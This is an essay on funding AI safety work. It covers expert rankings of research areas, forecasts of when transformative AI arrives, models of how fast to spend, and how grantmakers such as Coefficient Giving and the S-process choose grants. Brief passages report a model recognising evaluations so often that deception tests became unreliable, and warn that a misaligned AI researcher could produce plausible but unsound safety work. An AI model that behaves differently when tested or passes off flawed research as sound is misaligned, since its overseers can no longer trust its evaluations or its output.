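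A few developments since early 2025 allow a rough check of the IAPS ranking. Limiting what models learn to do in the first place ranked only 62nd, with an average tractability rating of 2.8 from five people who disagreed widely. *Deep Ignorance* then showed that filtering training data can do this. By July 2026, contributors to the Singapore document considered data filtering the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. The low tractability rating looks like a mistake, but five people are too few to attribute the mistake to the whole field.

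Tests for deception came third, with 4.25 for tractability. Since then, models have become better at recognising tests. According to the Singapore document, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, found that Claude 4.6 mentioned being tested so often that Apollo's results couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. The four people who rated this area may have been too optimistic, or they may have been right that funding would lead to progress, which could include discovering this problem.

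A proper check of the predictions would need a definition of success written in advance. IAPS asked respondents which indicators would best measure progress in each area, so some of the material may already exist. The two years respondents were asked to consider end between December 2026 and March 2027. Anyone who scores the predictions will also need to know how much money each area received, because Open Philanthropy was already planning to spend $40 million across 21 research topics while the survey was open, including on whether models can hide dangerous behaviour.

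## How should uncertain timelines change what gets funded?

The IAPS survey asked experts what $10 million could achieve in two years. A donor who expects transformative AI in 2028 has little use for work that takes longer, but one who expects it in 2050 has time to fund a doctorate, then a research group, and perhaps the new field that grows out of it. Serious forecasters disagree by about two decades on when transformative AI will arrive.

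### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will take over the work of AI companies. Its April report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), gives separate dates from two members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The philosopher Toby Ord published his estimate in *Broad Timelines* in March. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and the site Metaculus collects forecasts from its users. The dates below are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely to come before the date as after it.

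| Forecast (2026) | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April (Kokotajlo) | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Project, April (Lifland) | The same | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July | The "first general AI system", as the site defines it | October 2032 |
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
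| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |

A company might let its programmers go years before AI could do every other office job, so the first row doesn't contradict the last. But differing definitions can't explain the whole range. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That definition is about as demanding as the institute's, but his date is 20 years earlier than the panel's 2050. The panel's date also assumes that AGI arrives this century. The median panellist gave that an 80% chance, which makes the chance of AGI by 2050 roughly 40%.

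The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much closer. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. METR then published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that most of the acceleration by October 2026 came from using AI in the research.

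Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI. This is a different milestone from April's automated coder, so the gap between the two dates doesn't measure how much the group changed its forecast. A fairer comparison is with August, when Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish member, gave the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November the group also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

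A donor should be wary of relying entirely on that update. METR said the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details would help others go faster.

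The forecasting model had also just failed to anticipate the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's report. Even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of one that large, and they couldn't settle why. Their simple extrapolations, which don't use the full model, put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. These offer some support, but several rely on the same METR estimates or on Anthropic's own figures. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog commentary, reports that METR's findings moved many other people towards shorter timelines too. If so, this winter's forecasts will agree partly because the forecasters all read the same heavily redacted report.

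Past forecasting errors suggest earlier dates, though. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Nearly everyone had expected too little progress, including AI experts, and superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions) were among those who expected the least. Company leaders had expected slightly too much. This is only one short period, but it is a reason to move the panel's 2050 estimate somewhat earlier.

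### A quick project or a slow one

Suppose our donor is choosing between two options, with numbers invented for illustration. A quick project yields 1 unit of good no matter when AI arrives. A training programme yields 3 units if AI arrives after the programme finishes, and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that AI arrives after the programme finishes, the programme's expected value is 3q, so it is better than the quick project only if q is more than one third.

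She therefore only has to decide whether q is above one third, without picking a year. Suppose the programme takes five years, including the time its graduates need to do something useful. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, so q is 0.8 and the programme is worth 2.4 units. In March, Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term and 35% during the next, which ends in January 2033. A programme finishing then would have a q of 0.37 and be worth 1.11 units, barely more than the quick project. He has since moved his estimate earlier, so he would probably now choose the quick project.

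If she can't decide which forecast to believe, she should average the probabilities rather than the dates. If she gives equal weight to Ord's 0.8 and a much more pessimistic 0.2, q is 0.5 and the programme is worth 1.5 units. That makes it the better choice, even though it would be the worse one under the pessimistic forecast alone.

The same arithmetic applies to other slow projects. A doctorate that starts now and ends in late 2031 keeps about 80% of its value on Ord's estimate, and so does a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have a real impact. The IAPS respondents rated access control as important but slow. Before discounting, a five-year programme on it would need to be at least 1.25 times as valuable as a quick project if q is 0.8, and at least five times as valuable if q is 0.2.

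The example undervalues slow work, since doctoral students write papers before they graduate. It also overvalues quick work. Cook and Corlouer (2022) guessed in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* that only 1% to 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. If the quick project keeps 30% of its value when AI comes late, it is worth (1 − q) + 0.3q, and the programme is worth more once q passes about 27%.

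### Why early arrival deserves extra weight

Many people will be able to work on a danger that arrives in 2060, but only people working now can do anything about one that arrives in 2028. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, built a model on this. He assumed, as in his work on logarithmic returns, that the next unit of effort is worth 1/x. Here x is everything that anyone will spend on the problem before the solution is due, which is much less if AI arrives early. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the five decades after that:

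value of early-AI work ÷ value of late-AI work = (chance of early ÷ chance of late) × (relevance of today's early-AI work ÷ relevance of today's late-AI work) × (total resources if late ÷ total resources if early)

The relevance term accounts for people being better able to foresee what a near problem will look like than a distant one. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on later AI, even though early AI was much less likely.

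He then tried the opposite extreme, in which work done today keeps attracting more work. If effort on a problem grows exponentially, someone who adds 1% to everything done so far adds 1% to the total at every later date. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. With a median estimate of three times as much past work on late AI, the ratio is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late AI about 1.5 times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

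Both figures are very imprecise. Multiplying the lowest estimates of the three ratios in the first model gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The estimates are also 11 years old. His early period ends around 2035, and the Metaculus median now falls inside it. If the two periods are equally likely and nothing else has changed, the models give 15 and 3, both in favour of early AI. Other things have changed, because far more people now work on AI safety, but the update is still fairly clearly towards early AI.

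The early arrival of advanced AI would also affect which grants can help. Lifland and colleagues conclude from their 2027 forecast that pausing or substantially slowing frontier development is urgent, because companies aren't on track to align a superhuman researcher. They would prefer an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A donor who agrees would look for policy groups that already have staff and contacts, since a new institute that opens in 2028 would be too late.

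If such a campaign worked, it would change the timeline, which the calculations so far don't account for. In the worked example, a quick project that delays AI raises q and therefore the value of every training programme. The odds of success are hard to judge. Anthropic's chief executive called for a voluntary slowdown in September. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

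### Why slow projects still belong

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, July 2014) argues that most people should put off direct research. Someone who spends a decade on a distant danger may discover that it was the wrong danger or the wrong approach, that others would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord called this nearsightedness and thought it might make specific research done now worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

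He thought other kinds of work were better done early. A change of direction does more good the sooner it happens. Training improves a person's work for the rest of their career, and recruiting people who recruit others can produce exponential growth until it reaches a plateau. With less confidence, he also mentioned research that has to go through many stages in order, since more money later can't fully shorten the process. He made exceptions for some early direct research, mostly because of side effects such as showing whether a risk is credible or giving a new movement something concrete to point to.

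Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Over a shorter period, the argument from growth is much weaker. If one recruit leads to others at 21% a year, the rate at which McAleese's technical head count grew, there would be about 300 people after 30 years but fewer than three after five years. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem once researchers can experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones.

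Even so, Ord thinks people in the field underrate projects that take five years or more. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He also recalls meeting Allan Dafoe ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These examples were picked in hindsight and leave out anyone who spent ten years on a field that never took off. Ord guesses, more cautiously, that if a person's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for them.

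If AI does come late, the world will have changed by then. By 2035 the leading AI companies may be different, unemployment may be in double digits, and the American president will be someone else. A grant tailored to one company's current safety policy would probably be worthless. Training people who can move between problems is safer, and so is building an institution that governments of different parties trust. More money may also be available if AI company shares hold their value, which would make a dollar saved for the 2030s less valuable and people who know how to use the money more valuable.

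### Dividing a budget between the two

A large funder can fund work for both early and late AI. Suppose a foundation has $10 million and thinks there is a 30% chance of early AI. Money spent on one scenario doesn't help in the other, and returns in each are logarithmic. If nobody else will ever contribute, the best split matches the probabilities, with $3 million for early AI and $7 million for late AI.

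Suppose other donors will add $10 million if AI comes late. The foundation should then put $6 million into the early scenario and $4 million into the late one. This brings total funding to $6 million and $14 million, which is a 30 to 70 split again. If the other donors will add more than about $23 million, the foundation should spend everything on the early scenario, even though it is less likely.

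The same reasoning can favour slow projects if other funders already support enough projects that would help if AI comes early. Ord suspects this may have happened. He thinks governments, civil society and academics do too little to prepare for early AI, but that people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against it and may even be betting that it will come early. He isn't sure, because nobody can see the whole portfolio. The field maps described so far don't help, since none records how long a project will take to produce results, but a mapmaker could ask each organisation for an estimate.

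An even split between short-timeline and long-timeline work is usually a mistake for a small donor. A gift of $500,000 can't change the balance of a field expected to receive $1.8 billion, so she can give all of it to whichever side she thinks others have neglected.

Both Ord and Cotton-Barratt worry about how a bet on early AI will look if AI comes late. If funders justify their grants by saying that AI will arrive in 2027, and it doesn't, critics may dismiss the whole field. Funders could easily write "there is a substantial chance" in the grant announcement instead.

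### How much to spend each year

Cook and Corlouer took up the related problem of how quickly to spend a fund. They imagined one funder who controls all the money set aside for risks from AGI and each year buys some research and some influence over AI developers, investing whatever is left. With x and y for yearly spending on research and influence, their best guesses give these equations for money M, research R and influence I:

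dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

The return on savings, r, starts at 20% a year because money in the effective altruism movement had been growing that fast, then falls to 8.5%. With an exponent of 0.3, doubling research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research. Influence also has diminishing returns and loses half its value in about 2.8 years. Competition lowers c, which makes influence more expensive.

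Research and influence determine preparedness, S. The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives in a given year is an S-shaped function, 1/(1 + e^(−l(S − S₀))), where l sets the curve's steepness and S₀ is the preparedness that gives a 50% chance. The funder multiplies this chance by the probability that AGI arrives that year, discounts the result by 2% a year for other disasters that could make the work useless, and adds up the results for all years. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

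The table shows the average share of the fund to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The harder cases also have a less steep curve. Cook and Corlouer give more than one figure for two of the hard cases.

| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
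| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Difficulty has opposite effects in the first column and the other two, probably because of the S-shaped curve. If the problem is hard, small sums achieve little, so a funder with decades left does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but with a 2030 median there is no time to save.

Their overall advice was to spend at least 5% a year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated the actual rate at no more than 3%. At medium difficulty, the best spending schedule beats a constant 4% a year by about 39% if the median timeline is 2030, but by only 12% if it is 2050.

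Suppose a foundation has $100 million, pays out 5% at the start of each year, and earns 8.5% on the rest. After three years it has about $110 million. If it pays out 30% a year instead, it has about $44 million. Spending at the faster rate is right if AI arrives in the fourth year, but it leaves the foundation with much less to give if the best projects appear in the tenth.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of his guesses for them. When he later replaced fixed guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was only 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. The lower figure seems a better starting point for a funder with no firm view on timelines. However, his ranges date from 2022, and a funder who accepts the newer forecasts should use a higher one.

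Some of the model's assumptions matter more than its inputs. Cook and Corlouer think their model's biggest weakness is how it treats research by outsiders. If academics and companies will solve the problem anyway, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The model also treats AGI's arrival date as fixed, so it doesn't count any delay that advocacy might achieve. And it assumes that a funder can always find projects to fund, whereas real funders may not be able to assess projects quickly enough.

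In the second version of the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the heaviest spending comes after AGI's most likely arrival date. This is because Cook and Corlouer assumed the field's resources would at first grow by 40% a year, so waiting for more of them outweighed the growing risk of being too late. Slower growth would weaken that conclusion. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wondered whether the late peak was absurd enough to refute the model. The same reader objected that 2% was far too high a discount for disasters other than AI, and a lower rate would favour slower spending.

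At least the direction of the main result doesn't depend on this one model. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a simpler model, in which donors decide once a decade and still value any money left after AGI arrives. Shorter timelines also led to faster spending in that model, and in an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value.

Funders can't easily compare the actual rate in 2026 with any of these figures, because nobody knows how much money to count as the fund. The $1.8 billion that charitable funders expected to give is 10% of an $18 billion fund and 3% of a $60 billion one. Pledges from Anthropic's staff and founders could support either fund size, depending on how much of that money donors intend for AI safety.

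Better forecasts are also worth paying for. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated that a funder who is nearly certain of medium timelines but learns that they are short gains 40% in the model by changing its spending. The gain from learning the opposite is 20%. An investigation like METR's may therefore be a good use of safety money even though it doesn't directly make any system safer.

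### When AI can do the research

METR found that Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and that AI working entirely on its own isn't yet what drives progress. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae, METR considered these answers very weak evidence. One person's speed-up also doesn't carry over to a whole company. But if even a small part of the speed-up reaches safety research, five salaries paid this year may buy work that would cost much less next year.

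Suppose $1 million buys 1 unit of research now, or 2 units in a year's time with better AI. If there is a 20% chance that next year will be too late, waiting yields an expected 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units. On these invented numbers, waiting is better as long as the chance of being too late is below 50%. But the two inputs are linked, because faster AI progress makes the research cheaper and also brings the deadline closer.

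Groups outside the AI companies may not get the cheaper research in time. The Indian Express reports that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration were unreleased. A charity that saves its money to buy AI labour can only buy what companies sell, which may lag behind what those companies use to build their next model. It could ask a company for early access, but that would be awkward if its job is to scrutinise that company.

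AI will not speed up all safety research equally. If AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, it will help more with comparing two training methods on a benchmark than with working out whether a model that passes every test has safe goals. A funder can reasonably postpone large batches of routine experiments, unless it needs the results to decide what to do next. It has more reason to pay now for hard conceptual work, for tests of whether AI-written research is correct, and for people experienced enough to notice mistakes that look plausible.

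Research on monitoring and controlling AI has to come before anyone relies on automated researchers. Lifland and colleagues warn that using a misaligned superhuman researcher to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. A misaligned system could produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, and having another copy check the work wouldn't help much.

Cook and Corlouer suggested that users of their model could represent AI assistants through its "fire alarm", a period when funders know AGI is close and spend what they can. By default, they assumed that doubling this late spending would produce about 3.5% more research, because the useful work might happen only inside secure labs. AI labour could raise that figure a lot, since a funder can buy computing time in a day but can't hire an experienced researcher that quickly. A reserve for computing therefore makes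 more sense than one for salaries. But a reserve helps only if the funder recognises the alarm, and Ord doubts that the uncertainty about timelines will clear up before AGI arrives.

Some funding already depends on AI successfully automating research. Resolution has a $160 million grant and plans to automate research, and Anthropic has reported results from automated alignment researchers this year. Spent in one year, Resolution's grant would equal about 9% of what the main charitable funders expected to give in 2026. Before making another grant of that size, a funder should ask whether the AI has succeeded only on problems that can be scored automatically, and whether independent researchers have checked its work on other problems. The funder could pay for people and tests first, then release the money for computing once the AI's work passes those tests. On a 2027 timeline, the two stages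 would have to be a few months apart.

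## How do funders choose grants, and do maps guide them?

Very few people make decisions like that. A grantmaker who left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. If they handled all of the $1.8 billion that the main charitable funders expected to give in 2026, each would direct $30 million to $60 million. He spent only 20 minutes on the estimate, but even twice as many people would be few for that much money.

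Public descriptions of grantmaking come mostly from grantmakers, often in posts that invite job applications, and from 80,000 Hours, which Coefficient funds. These sources all have a reason to make the work look difficult and important, but their descriptions are still the best guide to what happens between a first conversation and a payment.

### From a lead to a grant

Grantmakers spend much of their time looking for projects. According to 80,000 Hours, they find people with interesting ideas by going to conferences, publishing requests for proposals and reading new work, and may ask these people what they would do with a million dollars. They also suggest projects to groups they already know. For example, Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, thought the think tank IAPS should run a fellowship in practical policy skills. IAPS had considered this before, but his advice and a grant persuaded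 it to go ahead.

Jake Mendel, who makes technical grants at Coefficient, described a more dramatic case in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025). Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing in an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to plan something bigger and, after several conversations, gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on mathematically proving that software meets its specification. Both founders say they probably wouldn't have aimed so high without the grant, which is decent evidence that Mendel changed their plans. The successes he mentions, a place in the start-up programme Y Combinator and a high valuation, show that investors like the company but not that it has made AI safer.

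Once a proposal exists, the grantmaker has to judge the idea and the people. In some other areas of philanthropy, funders often make a quick estimate of cost-effectiveness. AI safety grantmakers rely more on rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. They save calculations for smaller questions, such as how many people will attend a conference or how likely a bill is to pass Congress. Coefficient's general aim is for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as giving a dollar to someone earning $50,000 a year. It is hard to see how anyone could measure an alignment grant on that scale, so whether a proposal meets the standard must depend largely on the grantmaker's judgement.

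Applicants may make their own projects look better than they are, so grantmakers also talk to former colleagues and independent experts. In an example that 80,000 Hours blended from several real cases, an applicant's last project fell apart because they screamed at their staff, but they have since had anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. A field map can't help a grantmaker much in deciding whether to fund that applicant.

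A single RFP may bring in 500 proposals. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever information would make him say no fastest, so he can concentrate on the strongest proposals and not keep the other applicants waiting. This is a sensible use of his time, but it probably disadvantages people whose ideas take longer to explain.

Besides accepting or rejecting a proposal as written, a grantmaker can fund part of the work, promise more money if the group reaches a milestone, or offer to fund the same team for a different project. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant then needs approval from only one other person, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Coefficient approved the first $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's mathematical institute 12 days after the first conversation. Speed can decide whether a project happens. Catherine Brewer,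 a Coefficient grantmaker, recalled a seed grant to two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and had other job offers. She thought a slower decision would probably have lost them.

Staff expertise affects which subjects get money. One of Mendel's colleagues said that without him, Coefficient would have made fewer and less useful grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas much less well. The colleague also suspected that Coefficient was neglecting other areas of similar size because it had no one who knew them. So an area may look empty on a map partly because nobody at the largest funder feels able to judge it.

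### Project Tailwind and the list of gaps

Funders may find a gap but have no one to fill it. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient staff wrote that most activities that could improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them. Their examples include policy work in neglected countries, better specifications of how models should behave, and tools for information security. They attributed these gaps mainly to a lack of promising applications.

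In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser describes how his team at Coefficient tries to fill such gaps. The team identifies something the field lacks, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies or technology to check whether parties are keeping an agreement. It then recruits a founder and helps the new project start quickly. Starting projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, so the team closed a request for proposals to free up time for it.

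Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders, opens this search to the public. The smallest grants give founders 9 to 18 months to test an idea and build a team, but they can apply for the next stage right away if the idea looks good after three months. The largest grants, from $20 million to more than $200 million, are for exceptional new teams or established organisations, according to Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Promising candidates submit a proposal, and the strongest may go straight to a short pitch meeting, after which Coefficient aims to decide quickly. It automatically filters out submissions that are unrelated to catastrophic AI risk or that its systems flag as AI-written, and it doesn't promise everyone a reply.

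Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders who wouldn't think to apply. Its *About Project Tailwind* announces a talent scout programme, a bounty for successful referrals, and pitch days with other organisations.

A funder's list of gaps has an advantage over outsiders' maps. Coefficient knows which proposals it has received and which it has rejected, and it has money for anyone who can do the work. But the list also depends on Coefficient's own strategy, and it doesn't show founders whether earlier attempts failed. Coefficient seems aware of these limits, since it invites ideas that aren't on the list and strongly recommends that founders first talk to anyone who may already be working on the problem. Founders may then find it better to start a team inside an existing organisation.

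### How the S-process divides a budget

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises the donor Jaan Tallinn using a more formal method, which it calls the S-process ("S" for "simulation") and credits to Andrew Critch, Tallinn and Oliver Habryka. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has served on three of the fund's panels, says Tallinn wanted to be able to tell people that donation decisions were out of his hands, so that they wouldn't use every conversation to ask him for money (*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*). But funders have the final say.

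Each panel member, or recommender, reads the applications and draws a curve for each one showing the marginal value of funding. The curve starts at the value of the first dollar and falls to zero where more money would be useless. Recommenders adjust their curves as they discuss the applications over several meetings. In the 2021 round, software then went through the recommenders in turn, each time allocating $1,000 to the group with the highest marginal value on that recommender's curve.

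Suppose two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $100,000 each to allocate among three groups. Each estimates that the value of another dollar falls in a straight line as a group's total funding rises. The last column shows how the software would allocate the whole $200,000 if it averaged their curves.

| Group | Ana's curve | Ben's curve | Taking turns | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | Starts at 10, zero at $200,000 | Starts at 4, zero at $200,000 | $90,000 | $126,000 |
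| Beta | Starts at 6, zero at $120,000 | No value | $10,000 | $17,000 |
| Gamma | No value | Starts at 8, zero at $160,000 | $100,000 | $57,000 |

Ana gives her first $80,000 to Alpha, which lowers the value to her of another dollar there from 10 to 6. A dollar to Beta is now worth the same to her, so she splits her last $20,000 between the two. Ben gives everything to Gamma because even his last dollar there is worth 3 to him, more than a dollar to Alpha would be. Gamma gets half the budget, although Ana thinks it is worthless. With averaging, Gamma would lose $43,000 because of her low opinion.

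Because recommenders take turns, a project needs only one enthusiastic recommender. This helps unusual projects, but it also gives the other recommenders little power to stop a project they think is a mistake.

It also rewards groups for asking for more money. If Alpha convinced Ana that it could use $400,000 instead of $200,000, its curve would fall half as fast. After $100,000, another dollar to Alpha would still be worth 7.5 to her, so Beta would get nothing. Ana could correct for this by drawing a different curve, but only if she noticed that Alpha's request was inflated.

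The fund now combines the two approaches. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports $34.33 million in recommendations, of which $3.58 million came from a simulated recommender that averaged everyone's curves. The 12 human recommenders worked in three tracks, with six people on the Main Track and three each on tracks for fairness and freedom. About a third of the 88 recommendations listed got all their money from a single track. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute got $1.56 million of its $1.61 million from the Freedom Track. Its two leaders were on the Main Track, and recommenders normally can't fund organisations where they have a conflict of interest, so this split doesn't necessarily mean that Main Track recommenders thought little of the institute.

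Which recommenders a funder chooses, and how much it trusts each one, can matter more than how it planned to divide the budget. The fund had expected the Fairness and Freedom tracks to recommend $2 million to $4 million each. The Fairness Track ended up with $1.8 million and the Freedom Track with nearly $14 million.

The precise-looking curves often rest on quick judgements. Mowshowitz worked well beyond the required hours in 2024 and 2025 but still couldn't seriously investigate every promising application, so he had to rely heavily on heuristics. Quick judgements did less damage in 2021, because good applicants were so scarce that any one recommender, if given all the money, would have returned a substantial part of it. By 2025 there were more good applications than the fund could support, so an error in a curve was more likely to take money from a better project.

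A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months, which is a long time for a group about to run out of money. The fund also gives smaller "speculation grants", most of them within a month of approval. An applicant normally has to win one to be sure that the recommenders will consider its application, so an early judgement by one of the fund's chosen "speculators" affects who reaches the main round.

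About $9.7 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if other donors give too. A match doesn't necessarily double the good a donor's gift does, since Tallinn might otherwise have spent the money on something equally useful.

### Letting regrantors decide alone

Manifund's regranting programme goes further and lets one person decide without a panel. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes a public platform where regrantors can make grants within days. A researcher with a regranting budget might hear that a colleague needs $20,000 for an experiment, read the plan that evening and approve the money the same week, without having to explain the idea to a committee that has never met the colleague.

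Suppose ten regrantors each independently have a 10% chance of liking an unusual project. The chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the same ten people voted and the project needed six votes, it would almost never get funding. A valuable idea that few people understand has a much better chance with regrantors, but so does a harmful one, since nine sceptics can't stop the one person who mistakenly wants to fund it. Real regrantors share friends and read the same blogs, so their opinions are less independent than in this example.

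Regranting also uses the judgement of people who don't want to become full-time grantmakers. A critic of Coefficient sent it a list of about ten people he thought would judge technical work well. Many didn't want to leave their research, but would have considered part-time regranting. Mowshowitz thinks individual donors should favour good people they know about and large funders don't, especially if the work is hard to describe on an application form. A donor who knows why others missed a project has less reason to worry that others examined and rejected it.

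The drawback of regranting is that regrantors may mostly fund people they know. Publishing every grant lets others see whether they do, but it doesn't help a stranger get a first meeting with a regrantor.

### Are grantmakers really the bottleneck?

Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year, and he thinks $100 million is plausible. Mendel's figures are similar. His technical team had three grant investigators in late 2025 and was on course to give over $140 million that year, or about $47 million each. He says that when the team tripled in size, its grants also roughly tripled, with no apparent drop in how much good each dollar did. If he is right, a shortage of staff was holding back useful spending. But the team judged the quality of its own grants, and he was using the result to recruit more colleagues.

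A commenter who has worked as a temporary recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found the claim puzzling. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. The fund's recommenders direct millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time work. He argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do the same, and if it doesn't, the fund should stop.

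Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from someone other than Coefficient, or its extra spending may do some good but not enough to meet Coefficient's bar. It may have expanded its plans since its last grant, or be waiting for someone at Coefficient to review it. He added that most of the new staff would develop strategy and create projects, which takes much more time than responding to applications.

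Only the last two of those reasons describe a shortage of staff; the first two describe a scarcity of other donors and a high bar for grants. Coefficient could evidently spend more without hiring anyone if it accepted weaker grants, so Muehlhauser must be claiming that more grantmakers would find better grants. That is plausible, and the Theorem grant may be an example, but the amount of money a grantmaker moves doesn't show that more grantmakers would find better grants.

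Coefficient also now spends much more per employee by making larger grants, which surely take more work than small ones, but not in proportion to their size. It committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. They include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress.

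The shortage probably hurts small, unfamiliar projects most. In 2019 Coefficient gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS. A grantmaker responsible for $100 million a year would have to make 400 grants of that size, more than one a day. The same person could instead spend the money on five large renewals and have time to meet the grantees.

Hiring more grantmakers isn't easy either. Muehlhauser extended the deadline for his hiring round because too few people had applied. Mendel was the only candidate still under consideration when Coefficient offered him his job. He says that few good researchers want to stop doing research, and that Coefficient fears lowering its standards much would do long-term harm. He accepts that it may have set them too high. Muehlhauser says generalist jobs often suit people straight out of university and names four colleagues as examples. Another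 commenter pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. A funder that says it needs more people may therefore not be likely to hire applicants without such a background.

### One funder, many decisions

Coefficient expects to provide more than half of the main charitable funding in 2026. According to Muehlhauser, it also advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions of dollars to give, so an organisation that applies to three of these funders might get what amounts to one assessment.

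Coefficient also paid for the 2025 shallow review. The reviewers rarely judged which agendas deserved money, which limits how much they could favour their funder. But they still had to decide what counted as safety research and how to describe it. If they learned what was important partly from Coefficient's grantees and RFPs, Coefficient could see its own priorities reflected in their map and take that as confirmation. There is no evidence that Coefficient tried to influence the review, but funding from several rival donors would make this circularity less likely.

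The critic who proposed regranting thinks Coefficient could fund more work on the hardest parts of alignment but mostly doesn't, because few of its grantmakers understand that work well. He thinks this is partly because most researchers who talk to grantmakers want money for something specific, so grantmakers have to discount what they say. Hiring someone with the right expertise might help, but whoever does the hiring needs some way to recognise that expertise.

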